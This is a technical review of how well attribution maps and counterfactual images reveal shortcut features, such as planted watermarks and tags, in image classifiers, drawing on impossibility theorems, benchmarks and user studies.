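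In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons were about the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

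Choosing between attribution maps by intuition works particularly badly when looking for shortcuts. If one map highlights the dog and another highlights the watermark, the auditor will find the first more sensible and discard the second, which is the evidence of a fault.

Sarpong and Commey propose a better procedure. The first step is to check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The second is to compare their baselines and how they treat hidden features. The third is to rerun each method with a larger budget to see how much of the difference is sampling error. A conflict counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these steps. A plain gradient and a KernelSHAP map would fail at the second step because they measure different quantities.

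*GRANITE* (2026) instead tries to reduce the disagreement between methods. It traces the disagreement to how methods handle feature interactions and correlated features, and it divides the possible inputs into regions where these matter less. For the toy classifier, the ideal boundary would be the line o + t = 1. Above it, neither feature has any effect. Below it, the score is o + t, and as long as their altered copies stayed in the region, the methods would agree except on whether to multiply by the feature's strength.

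### Impossibility theorems

Two methods may agree and still both be poor evidence of what the classifier does near the image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

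The difficulty shows up with classifiers that respond only to a tag. Completeness then fixes the tag's attribution as the score with the tag minus the score on the baseline, and nothing between those two points can affect it. Take a full-strength tag (t = 1), a baseline without one (t = 0) and three classifiers:

| Score | Attribution to the tag | Effect of slightly weakening the tag |
|---|---|---|
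| t | 1 | score falls |
| min(1, 2t) | 1 | no change |
| \|2t − 1\| | 0 | score falls twice as fast as for the first classifier |

The first two classifiers have the same attribution but behave differently near the image. The third has an attribution of zero, although its score is more sensitive to the tag than the other two scores are. Methods that only switch the tag on and off, including LIME and occlusion, also return zero for the third. Han and colleagues make the same point with a sine wave that is zero at both ends.

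The general theorem says that for any behaviour within a chosen distance of the feature's current value, and any attribution whatever, some model in the class has both. It needs a class rich enough to bend one way near the image and another way further off, which ordinary ReLU networks are. It follows that a user who sees only the attribution can't beat guessing in the worst case. If sensitivity is the chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance of reporting none when there is none, then

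sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

A worst case over all possible networks may not be typical of the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary networks on three image collections. They used each method's map to predict whether changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range would noticeably affect the score. Integrated Gradients and SHAP predicted this about as well as guessing would. So did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds noise to pixels, which the theorem doesn't cover. On tabular data, those three methods sometimes did much better than guessing. The image result is less damaging to audits than it sounds, because nobody would name a single pixel as a feature, and a method that fails on single pixels could still find a tag that covers hundreds of them.

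The theorem also does not cover a question that matters to auditors, which is what happens when the tag is removed altogether. It requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes the user asks about, so the proof does not apply if the baseline is the same photograph without the tag. For the third classifier, the attribution of 0 is then the right answer, since the score is 1 both with the tag and without it.

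### Later results, and what escapes

Work since then has mostly extended the negative results. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small models for which even exact SHAP scores are misleading, so removing KernelSHAP's sampling error would not fix the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a model is trained on correlated features, as a tag and an object usually are, no ranking of those features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete. The feature ranked first changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. This gives auditors more reason to repeat an audit after retraining than to distrust it, because the retrained classifier may actually rely on different features.

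In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was still possible after the user saw the prediction itself. If the user knows only that the classifier is differentiable, neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that the classifier's slopes and curvature are small, and counterfactuals become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast the score can change. Günther and colleagues prove this for tabular data and leave images to future work, but an attribution map probably also supports conclusions about other images only if the user knows something about how smooth the classifier is.

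Bilodeau and colleagues name three cases that escape their theorem. Nearly all these methods are reliable on linear models. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently tiny changes. And for larger changes, a user can simply alter the feature many times and run the classifier on each version. Suppose the score can change by at most L per unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε somewhere within a distance δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects the effect with probability

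1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the classifier are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when the pixels vary independently. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a chance of over 90%. If the auditor instead fades the whole watermark in and out as one feature, and the same limit L applies to its strength, five runs are again enough.

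## Tests of attribution maps on classifiers with planted shortcuts

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case over large classes of models, so experiments are needed to show how well attribution maps reveal shortcuts in ordinary image classifiers. In the best-known experiment, the maps revealed one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image as a list of statistics. Both recognised horses well. LRP maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, but maps for the Fisher-vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag.

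Editing the images confirmed the shortcut that the maps had suggested. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction from car to horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps one by one for all 20 classes without noticing that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the picture, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. They later found this with SpRAy, which sorts the maps for one class into clusters so that a person can look at a few typical maps. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

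Discoveries like these show that maps can reveal a shortcut, but not how often they miss one, because nobody has a list of the shortcuts in a real collection. They also don't show how often maps highlight a tag that the classifier ignores. To measure either rate, researchers need to know in advance what a classifier relies on, so they plant the shortcuts themselves.

### Building a classifier with a known answer

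A classifier trained on images with a planted artifact may not use the artifact, and if it does, it may also use other features. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so they took the correct map to be one that gives the whole score to the background.

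They compared this ideal map with the output of 15 methods using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, the plain gradient 0.62, LIME 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58.

Zhou and colleagues checked the ideal map and rejected it. A network trained on these photographs could be accurate using either the backgrounds alone or the animals alone. The toy classifier is similar, since either the tag or the object at full strength is enough for a score of 1. If it were tested on tags alone, the classifier would seem to need nothing else, and any method that gave the object half the credit would then score lower on the benchmark.

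Zhou and colleagues also point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. A map that leaves out exactly the dog could therefore mean the network relies on the dog's outline.

The 2020 benchmark included a more lenient ideal map, which weighted the background using the method's own map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. This test largely compares each method with itself, so the high scores are better evidence of consistency than of correctness. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, scored 0.075 against the first ideal map and 0.98 against the second.

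Zhou and colleagues' solution is to make everything except the artifact useless. They keep each image's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the artifact to the images whose new label is positive. A classifier that ignores the artifact can't expect an accuracy above

max(r, 1 − r)

which is 0.5 when r = 0.5. A classifier that reaches 95% on new images must therefore be using the artifact. Luck is not a realistic alternative, since the chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 labels correctly is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Under this kind of training, the toy classifier would become something close to score = t, and a good method should give the tag everything.

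If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, the classifier could recognise negatives by the empty space at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution scores anywhere in the combined area that the artifacts could occupy, whichever class the image belongs to.

Random labels determine what a successful classifier must use, but not every benchmark has this guarantee. In an example from *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023), a network's decisions disagreed with the feature importance that the synthetic data were supposed to establish. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier benchmarks and describes an alternative for images, in which parts of the image are altered and the changes in the predictions recorded.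 This bases the ground truth on the classifier's behavior, but the result still depends on the edits. In the toy image with o = 1 and t = 1, for example, removing only the tag would give the tag a true importance of 0.

### Bird photographs with random labels

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that a network easily confuses. They trained 100 classifiers, each on a random pair with one of five artifacts: blurring around the edge of the picture, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, or a watermark. They assigned the labels completely at random (r = 0.5) and added the artifact only to positive images. They analysed the 70% of classifiers that exceeded 95% accuracy.

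The methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME with its default quickshift segments, and a version of SHAP that uses gradients and takes other photographs as baselines. For each map, Zhou and colleagues calculated

share = Σ |s_i| inside the artifact's area / Σ |s_i| over the whole image

where s_i is the score of pixel i. The share should be close to 100% for these classifiers, however large the area is. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% where the artifact's area averaged 40% of the image. A random map would have given 40%.

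The result is poor, but a map like this could still be useful. If 69% of the score falls on 40% of the image, the average pixel inside the area scores about 3.3 times as much as the average pixel outside, and a viewer might well notice the difference. Thousands of faint scores elsewhere can lower the share a lot without being noticeable. The more serious problem is that SHAP's performance depended strongly on the type of artifact, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut can't choose the type.

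The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues think the networks detected the watermark and defaulted to "negative" when it was absent. This is the same difficulty LIME has with the husky without snow. Maps may therefore mislead about the reasons for negative predictions even when they are right about the reasons for positive ones.

As a classifier's accuracy rose during training, it must have relied more on the artifact, so the artifact's share of the attribution should have increased. It clearly did with SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and artifact. Changing the artifact's visibility also had no consistent effect, except with SHAP on watermarks. No method was dependable on the faint artifacts, which auditors most need help finding.

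In another test, Zhou and colleagues trained 120 classifiers with r between 0.5 and 1, so that the bird itself became informative again. There is no single correct share in this case, but Shapley values give a lower limit. Let a(M) be the accuracy possible from the artifact alone, a(O) the accuracy possible from the rest of the image, and suppose that the classifier is perfect. Then a(M) = 1, accuracy with both is 1, and accuracy with neither is 0.5. The artifact's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders:

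½ [ (1 − 0.5) + (1 − a(O)) ] = ½ (1.5 − a(O))

The two values add up to 0.5, so the artifact's share is 1.5 − a(O). Since a(O) can't exceed r, the share must be at least 1.5 − r. This minimum falls from 100% when the labels are random to 50% when they are all original, the same share the tag receives in the toy image with o = 1 and t = 1. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks, while the plain gradient did so only for images with the watermark. For the other artifacts, even SHAP did not follow it, although it is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

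Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before an audit, in which developers train classifiers that must use certain known features and check that the planned explanation method highlights those features. This is sensible advice, but the dry run would be better if it also included classifiers that ignore those features, because a method that highlights every watermark, whether or not the classifier uses it, would pass the first check.

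### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues included classifiers with planted shortcuts. It used X-rays of hands (to judge a child's stage of development), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs (to identify the breed). The planted signals were a hospital tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background, each tied to one class. The study used the spurious score to confirm which classifiers relied on a signal. It tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LIME.

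Three measures compare maps by SSIM:

- The known-signal measure compares a shortcut classifier's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a shortcut classifier and a clean classifier on images without the signal. A high value is bad, because an auditor who never sees the signal has nothing unusual to notice.
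- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a shortcut classifier and a clean classifier on images with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the clean classifier looks as if it has the shortcut.

The study treats values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The results for hand X-rays were:

| Signal and measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
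|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps mark the planted tag reasonably well when the classifier relies on it, but they hardly mark the planted blur. Guided backpropagation looks best on the known-signal measure but is also the most prone to false alarms, as one might expect, since its maps resemble an edge detector's output.

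Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely a clean classifier's map of a tagged image matched the ideal map for a shortcut classifier, one that uses only the tag. With the plain gradient on hand X-rays, the clean classifier's similarity was 0.56, not far below the shortcut classifier's 0.65. On dog photographs, the clean classifier's similarity was 0.76 and the shortcut classifier's was 0.71, so the map matched the ideal slightly better when the classifier didn't use the tag.

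The cause-for-concern results are less clear. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of untagged images don't reveal the shortcut, but on their own scale the similarity is only weak for every method except guided backpropagation, so the two classifiers' maps did differ. An auditor can't tell what that difference means, though, because two clean classifiers with different starting weights may also produce different maps. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) examined this kind of variation in networks that predict whether people will judge an image authentic, with each type of network trained from 10 random starting points. Grad-CAM's maps were highly consistent across training runs, and LIME's overlapped less.

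Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce attribution maps. One is concept activation, in which the user collects example images of a concept, such as X-rays with tags, and trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept from the network's internal activations. The method then measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move in the direction of that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when someone tested for them. Testing for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that the classifier also relied on a tag. Concept activation raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps.

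Training-point ranking estimates which training images most affected the prediction for a given test image. If a shortcut classifier receives a tagged X-ray, the top-ranked training images tend to have tags too, but an auditor would have to think of testing a tagged X-ray to see this. A common score for these rankings also made the shortcut classifier look better than the clean one. The score is the share of top-ranked images that come from the test image's own class, and a tag found in only one class increases that share.

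The study supports only narrow advice. Someone checking a suspected visible signal with an attribution map should use images that contain the signal and explain the score for the class it accompanied in training. Someone who can do this can usually also erase the signal and see how the score changes, which tests reliance directly.

### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants learned in advance that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median answers.

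| Explanation | Clean classifier, no warning | Clean classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and used concept activation rejected the shortcut classifier. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are ineffective against unknown shortcuts. The results are slightly more favorable to SmoothGrad, because its users rated the shortcut classifier one point below the clean one, while people with neither explanations nor a warning gave both a 4. But the SmoothGrad users' rating of 3 means they were undecided, which would not stop a hospital from buying the classifier. The medians are also noisy, since people who had a warning but no explanations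 preferred the shortcut classifier.

The 2020 study had a similar result with 54 people and the same scale. When people saw plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a clean classifier and 2 for one trained on spurious backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the shortcut classifier did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. The students in the husky and wolf experiment were much more decisive, perhaps because the experimenters had shown them a husky on snow that the classifier got wrong.

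### Shortcuts that a machine can see in the maps

If people don't find the shortcut, the maps may lack the information needed to identify it, or people may be unable to read that information. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human viewer with a second neural network, the detector. It takes one map and predicts whether the map came from a shortcut classifier or a clean one. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the detector did no better than chance.

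The experiment used three artifacts: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artifact, 100 shortcut classifiers and 100 clean classifiers were trained to recognise simple shapes. The detector learned from the Integrated Gradients maps of 70 classifiers of each kind and was tested on maps from the other 30 of each kind.

| Artifact | Detector's accuracy, flat shapes (dSprites) | Detector's accuracy, 3D shapes (3dshapes) |
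|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise | 72% | 98.7% |

On the 3D shapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate even when the image had no artifact and belonged to a class that had never appeared with the artifact. A person looking at the attribution maps for these images would see nothing suspicious. The maps therefore contain information that people miss, and Cardozo and colleagues suggest that researchers look for ways to extract it.

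They also criticise the SSIM-based measures. In a simulated example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect map scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images have a similarity close to zero, so the scale presumably depends on how one prepares the images. An SSIM of 0.65 is hard to interpret unless we know what a useless map would score in the same setting.

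The detector is of limited help to an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut. It was trained on 140 classifiers labelled as trained with or without a known artifact, and the auditor has no such collection. It may also be detecting side effects of training on altered images, such as greater tolerance of noise, rather than reliance on the artifact, because the clean classifiers were trained only on images without it. Ruling this out would require a third set of classifiers, trained on images where the artifact is just as common but unrelated to the label.

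### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In a February 2026 study that re-examines the horse finding, Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks on each of three sets of dog and cat photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, balanced set, and on none in the third. They then made attribution maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation) and two versions of LRP. The LRP settings were the ones that had highlighted the source tag in 2019.

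Their measure is the relative importance of the watermark's area:

relative importance = mean |s_i| in the watermark's area / mean |s_i| over the whole image

A value of 1 means the area is no more important than the rest of the photograph. If the maps reflect what the classifier learned about the label, relative importance should be much higher for networks trained on the 80/20 set than for the others.

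The watermark's relative importance was about 2 when it was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of which photographs the network was trained on. Across all three training sets, the watermark's presence in the test image explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (one version of LRP) of the variance in relative importance. Whether the network was trained on the 80/20 set or the balanced set explained at most 3%. That small difference was in the expected direction and statistically significant, but an auditor looking at one network's maps could not use it. Relative importance was highest in networks trained without any watermarks.

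Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly respond to salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image. An edge-detecting filter, which involves no classifier, also gave the watermark's area a higher value when the watermark was there, and so did averaging the brightness of the pixels.

They then reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks were just as accurate, but GradientSHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. So did Integrated Gradients for the networks trained on watermarked images. This fits the formulas, since Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies by the pixel's value, as the basic LRP rule in effect does. A pale watermark has large values under the usual encoding and small ones under the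 reversed encoding. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark more importance, probably because they respond to its edges.

A second experiment used brightness, which has no outline. The researchers darkened half the photographs of animals and brightened half the photographs of vehicles. Networks trained on these had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar photographs but only 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the label, so they relied heavily on brightness. Regardless of how the network was trained, every method except deconvolution gave brightness a larger share of importance in brighter test photographs and a smaller share in darker ones, although dark photographs were just as informative as bright ones. Only deconvolution gave brightness extra importance in both bright and dark photographs, and only for networks trained on the biased set.

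### Are the high scores errors?

A network trained on balanced photographs can respond to the watermark even though the watermark carries no information about the label. A high score for the watermark is therefore an error if the score is meant to measure how informative the watermark is, but not necessarily if it is meant to measure the network's reliance on it.

A map that highlights the watermark is easiest to defend for the networks that never saw one in training. Their AUROC was 0.90 on photographs without watermarks and 0.87 when half of each class had one, so the unfamiliar watermark evidently disturbed their predictions, and the map may be correct. The watermark is not a shortcut for these networks, but someone planning to use them on watermarked photographs would want to know that it affects the predictions.

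Networks trained on the balanced set are harder to judge. Their AUROC was about 0.89 with or without watermarks, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they may use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it to recover what lies underneath. A small variant of the toy classifier shows what this would do to a map. Suppose a translucent tag covers part of the object and part of the empty background. The first area has the value o + t, the second has the value t, and the classifier computes

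score = (o + t) − t = o

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline give the same scores here, because the classifier is linear:

| Image | Area over the object | Area over the background | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o = 0.4, no tag | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| o = 0.4, t = 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Adding the tag more than triples the total absolute importance, but the classifier's score stays at 0.4. The importance scores for the tag's two areas are correct, since changing either area alone would change the output. But adding or removing the whole tag makes no difference, so the classifier does not rely on it. An auditor who sees the tag highlighted would wrongly conclude that it does, even though the map is accurate.

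The variant also exposes a weakness in the measure. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, which removes the cancellation between positive and negative scores that distinguishes this classifier from one with a shortcut. Signed maps might tell their 80/20 networks from their balanced ones better than the 3% figure suggests, but they might not help a person, who would have to add up the positive and negative scores by eye.

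Clark and colleagues point out that suppression can't be the whole explanation, since the watermark's importance was highest in networks that had never learned to subtract it. They didn't measure how much each network's output changes when the watermark is added to a photograph, though they had every test photograph with and without it. If the balanced networks' outputs barely change while the watermark's importance doubles, the maps are poor evidence of reliance on it, whatever the reason.

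None of this overturns the horse finding, because edits to the images confirmed it. The 2019 maps are also some evidence against salience as a complete explanation, because the same tag in the same photographs stood out in the map of the Fisher-vector classifier but not in that of the neural network, which ignored it. However, this comparison is between two very different kinds of classifier and rests on selected examples. Clark and colleagues do undermine the inference that a classifier uses the tag because the map highlights it, when nobody has edited the images to check. Yona and Greenfeld had raised a related problem with the randomisation tests.

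### Pooling maps over many images

Some recent tests found that attribution maps track what a classifier has learned, at least on average. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, varying the proportion of training images that contained a planted watermark. It then ranked 12 types of image segment, including the watermark, by their average LRP score over the test set.

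The watermark began to stand out when it was in about 15% of the training images. At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3, although accuracy differed by only 3.6% between test images with and without watermarks. When the classifier had learned only the watermark, the rank was about 1.5 and the difference in accuracy was 50%. The test images were the same throughout, so salience alone can't explain the change in rank. But the watermark was already one of the 12 named segments, and an auditor could name a segment only for a feature they had thought of.

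*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar trend for a method that scores pixels in the training images by their influence. The researchers put a coloured square in the corner of some dog photographs, then tested the classifier on ships with the same square. As the share of dog photographs with the square increased, more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it.

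*Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with a shortcut at four different rates and measured how much importance several methods gave to real concepts in the image. That importance should fall as the classifier comes to depend on the shortcut, but for one concept-based method on photographs of faces, it rose (its correlation with the classifier's accuracy on clean images was −0.84). The rise was sharpest when every image contained the shortcut and accuracy without it had collapsed.

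Pooling maps across images also lets researchers test whether a pattern is due to chance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises earlier work for examining maps image by image without such tests. Its method, OSCAR, divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance over a whole dataset, and compares the rankings of three models. This comparison could separate what a classifier learned from what stands out in the photographs, if one of the models is a suitable reference. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the reference model should have seen the artifact in training without being able to benefit from it.

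### LIME

There is less evidence on LIME. It was one of the five methods that failed to concentrate their scores on the artifact in Zhou and colleagues' test, and it ranked near the middle of the 2020 comparison, whose ideal map was doubtful. Telnoff and colleagues found that whether LIME gave an identification code a high rank on scanned documents depended on the segmentation. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues did not run LIME, but it tested a concept method that also begins by dividing images into segments. The segmentation picked out the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. LIME would face the same difficulty with similar segments.

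Clark and colleagues left LIME out too, so it is not known whether it also favours salient watermarks. It may produce fewer false alarms, because it scores a whole segment at once and positive and negative effects within the segment cancel. In the variant of the toy classifier that subtracts the tag, a black segment covering both areas gets a coefficient of 0.4 with or without the tag, which is correct. But if a border separates the two areas, the coefficients are 0.9 and −0.5. LIME's usual display shows only the positive one, so the tagged part of the object looks more than twice as important as it did without the tag. Running LIME with several segmentations on networks trained in Clark and colleagues' three settings would show how often this happens.

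## How counterfactual images are generated

A counterfactual image shows a change that would alter the classifier's prediction, whereas an attribution map marks pixels without showing what change to them would do so. Software generates a counterfactual image by searching for the smallest edit that changes the prediction. Which features it changes depends heavily on how it measures the size of an edit.

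### The objective

Developers train a classifier by holding the images fixed and adjusting the network's weights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input x′ to minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier's score, y′ is the score the user wants, and d is the distance between the original x and the counterfactual x′. The number λ sets how much a wrong score counts relative to distance. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then repeats with larger values until the score is close enough to y′.

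For the toy classifier, score = min(1, o + t), we start with the image where o = 1 and t = 1, set y′ to 0.5, and use the squared straight-line distance for d. With λ = 10, the best counterfactual is o = t = 0.29, which scores 0.57. With λ = 100, it is o = t = 0.254, which scores 0.507. As λ increases, the values approach o = t = 0.25, the nearest point on the decision boundary o + t = 0.5. A score of exactly 0.5 still counts as positive, so the prediction flips just past this point. At that point, the object and the tag have each lost three-quarters of their strength. This is useful to know because removing either one alone leaves the score at 1.

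A gradient-based search that starts at the original image would never reach a counterfactual, because the gradient there is 0 and no value of λ would move the search. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

| Original image | Prediction | Nearest point on the boundary | Change to object | Change to tag |
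|---|---|---|---|---|
| o = 1, t = 1 | positive | o = 0.25, t = 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| o = 0.4, t = 1 | positive | o = 0, t = 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| o = 0.4, t = 0 | negative | o = 0.45, t = 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| o = 0, t = 0 | negative | o = 0.25, t = 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

In the second row, the image counts as positive only because of the tag, yet the nearest counterfactual erases the object and only halves the tag's strength. Straight-line distance penalises one large change more than two moderate ones, so this edit (distance 0.64) is nearer than weakening the tag alone to 0.1 (distance 0.9). The third row is more encouraging because the counterfactual adds a trace of tag to an image without one, which neither Integrated Gradients nor LIME could show. However, a tag at 5% strength might be too faint to notice.

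Wachter and colleagues prefer a different distance, which adds up the absolute changes after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features. If the object and the tag vary equally, strengthening the object by 0.1 in the third row adds the same distance as adding a tag of strength 0.1. The search could therefore return the image with the stronger object and no tag. This is why they warn that a counterfactual which leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

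### Why a search over pixels finds adversarial examples

The toy classifier has two inputs, but a colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528. Suppose the score changes at a rate of just 0.001 per unit of each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction favours the target class, changes the score by

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

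A change too small for anyone to see can flip most predictions, and its straight-line distance from the original image is only about 1.5. Changing a 22-by-22-pixel white tag to black gives a distance of about 38, so a search for the smallest change will find the invisible one instead.

Researchers call the result an adversarial example. The fast gradient sign method makes one in a single step,

x′ = x + η · sign(∇S(x))

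where S is the score for the target class and η is the size of the shift. Measuring distance by absolute changes doesn't solve the problem either. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, point out that changing a single pixel can be enough.

An adversarial example meets the objective, and the classifier does respond to the pattern. But nobody can name a faint pattern spread across 150,000 values, and it doesn't show an auditor whether the tag matters. Wachter and colleagues suggested that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They thought researchers would need to describe that space better before counterfactuals could reliably explain image classifiers.

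Most later methods supply this description with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) also mentions DISC, which learns about the data through an extra module that predicts the classifier's errors. Another option is to train the classifier to resist adversarial changes. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026), this gives more meaningful counterfactuals but often a much less accurate classifier. Such training also doesn't help someone auditing a classifier that is already in use.

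### Refilling a region

An inpainter, the kind of network that LIME-G uses to fill hidden segments, can also produce counterfactuals. The software deletes the part of the image under a mask, and the inpainter fills the gap. The software then searches for the smallest mask whose refilled image changes the prediction. For the toy image with o = 1 and t = 1, the mask would have to cover both the object and the tag.

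An ordinary inpainter isn't given the target class, so it can remove a horse but would add zebra stripes only by chance. A newer method, RCSB, uses an image-to-image generative model to create content for the target class inside a chosen region. According to *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), RCSB chooses the region using Integrated Gradients. The counterfactual can therefore change only what the attribution map ranked highly, and if a tag isn't ranked highly, the edit will leave it unchanged.

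### Searching a latent space

Some generative models build an image from a fairly short list of numbers, z, called a latent code. In an autoencoder, one network compresses an image into z and another, the decoder, reconstructs the image from it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. If G(z) is the image that the decoder or generator makes from z, the search minimises

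λ · loss( f(G(z)), y′ ) + d( x, G(z) )

over z instead of over the pixels. The software starts from a code that approximately reproduces the original. At each step it generates an image, runs the classifier, and carries the gradient back through both networks to update z. The output is the final G(z). Invisible noise is hard to reach this way, because the generator has learned to produce images like those in its training data.

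The quality of counterfactual images depends on the generator. Oueslati and colleagues note that GANs are often unstable to train and that autoencoders tend to give blurry images. In the comparisons that Guo and colleagues collected, a face-recognition network matched 35.7% of the faces edited by DiVE, an early latent-space method, to the original person, compared with 97.6% for STEEX, which uses a GAN.

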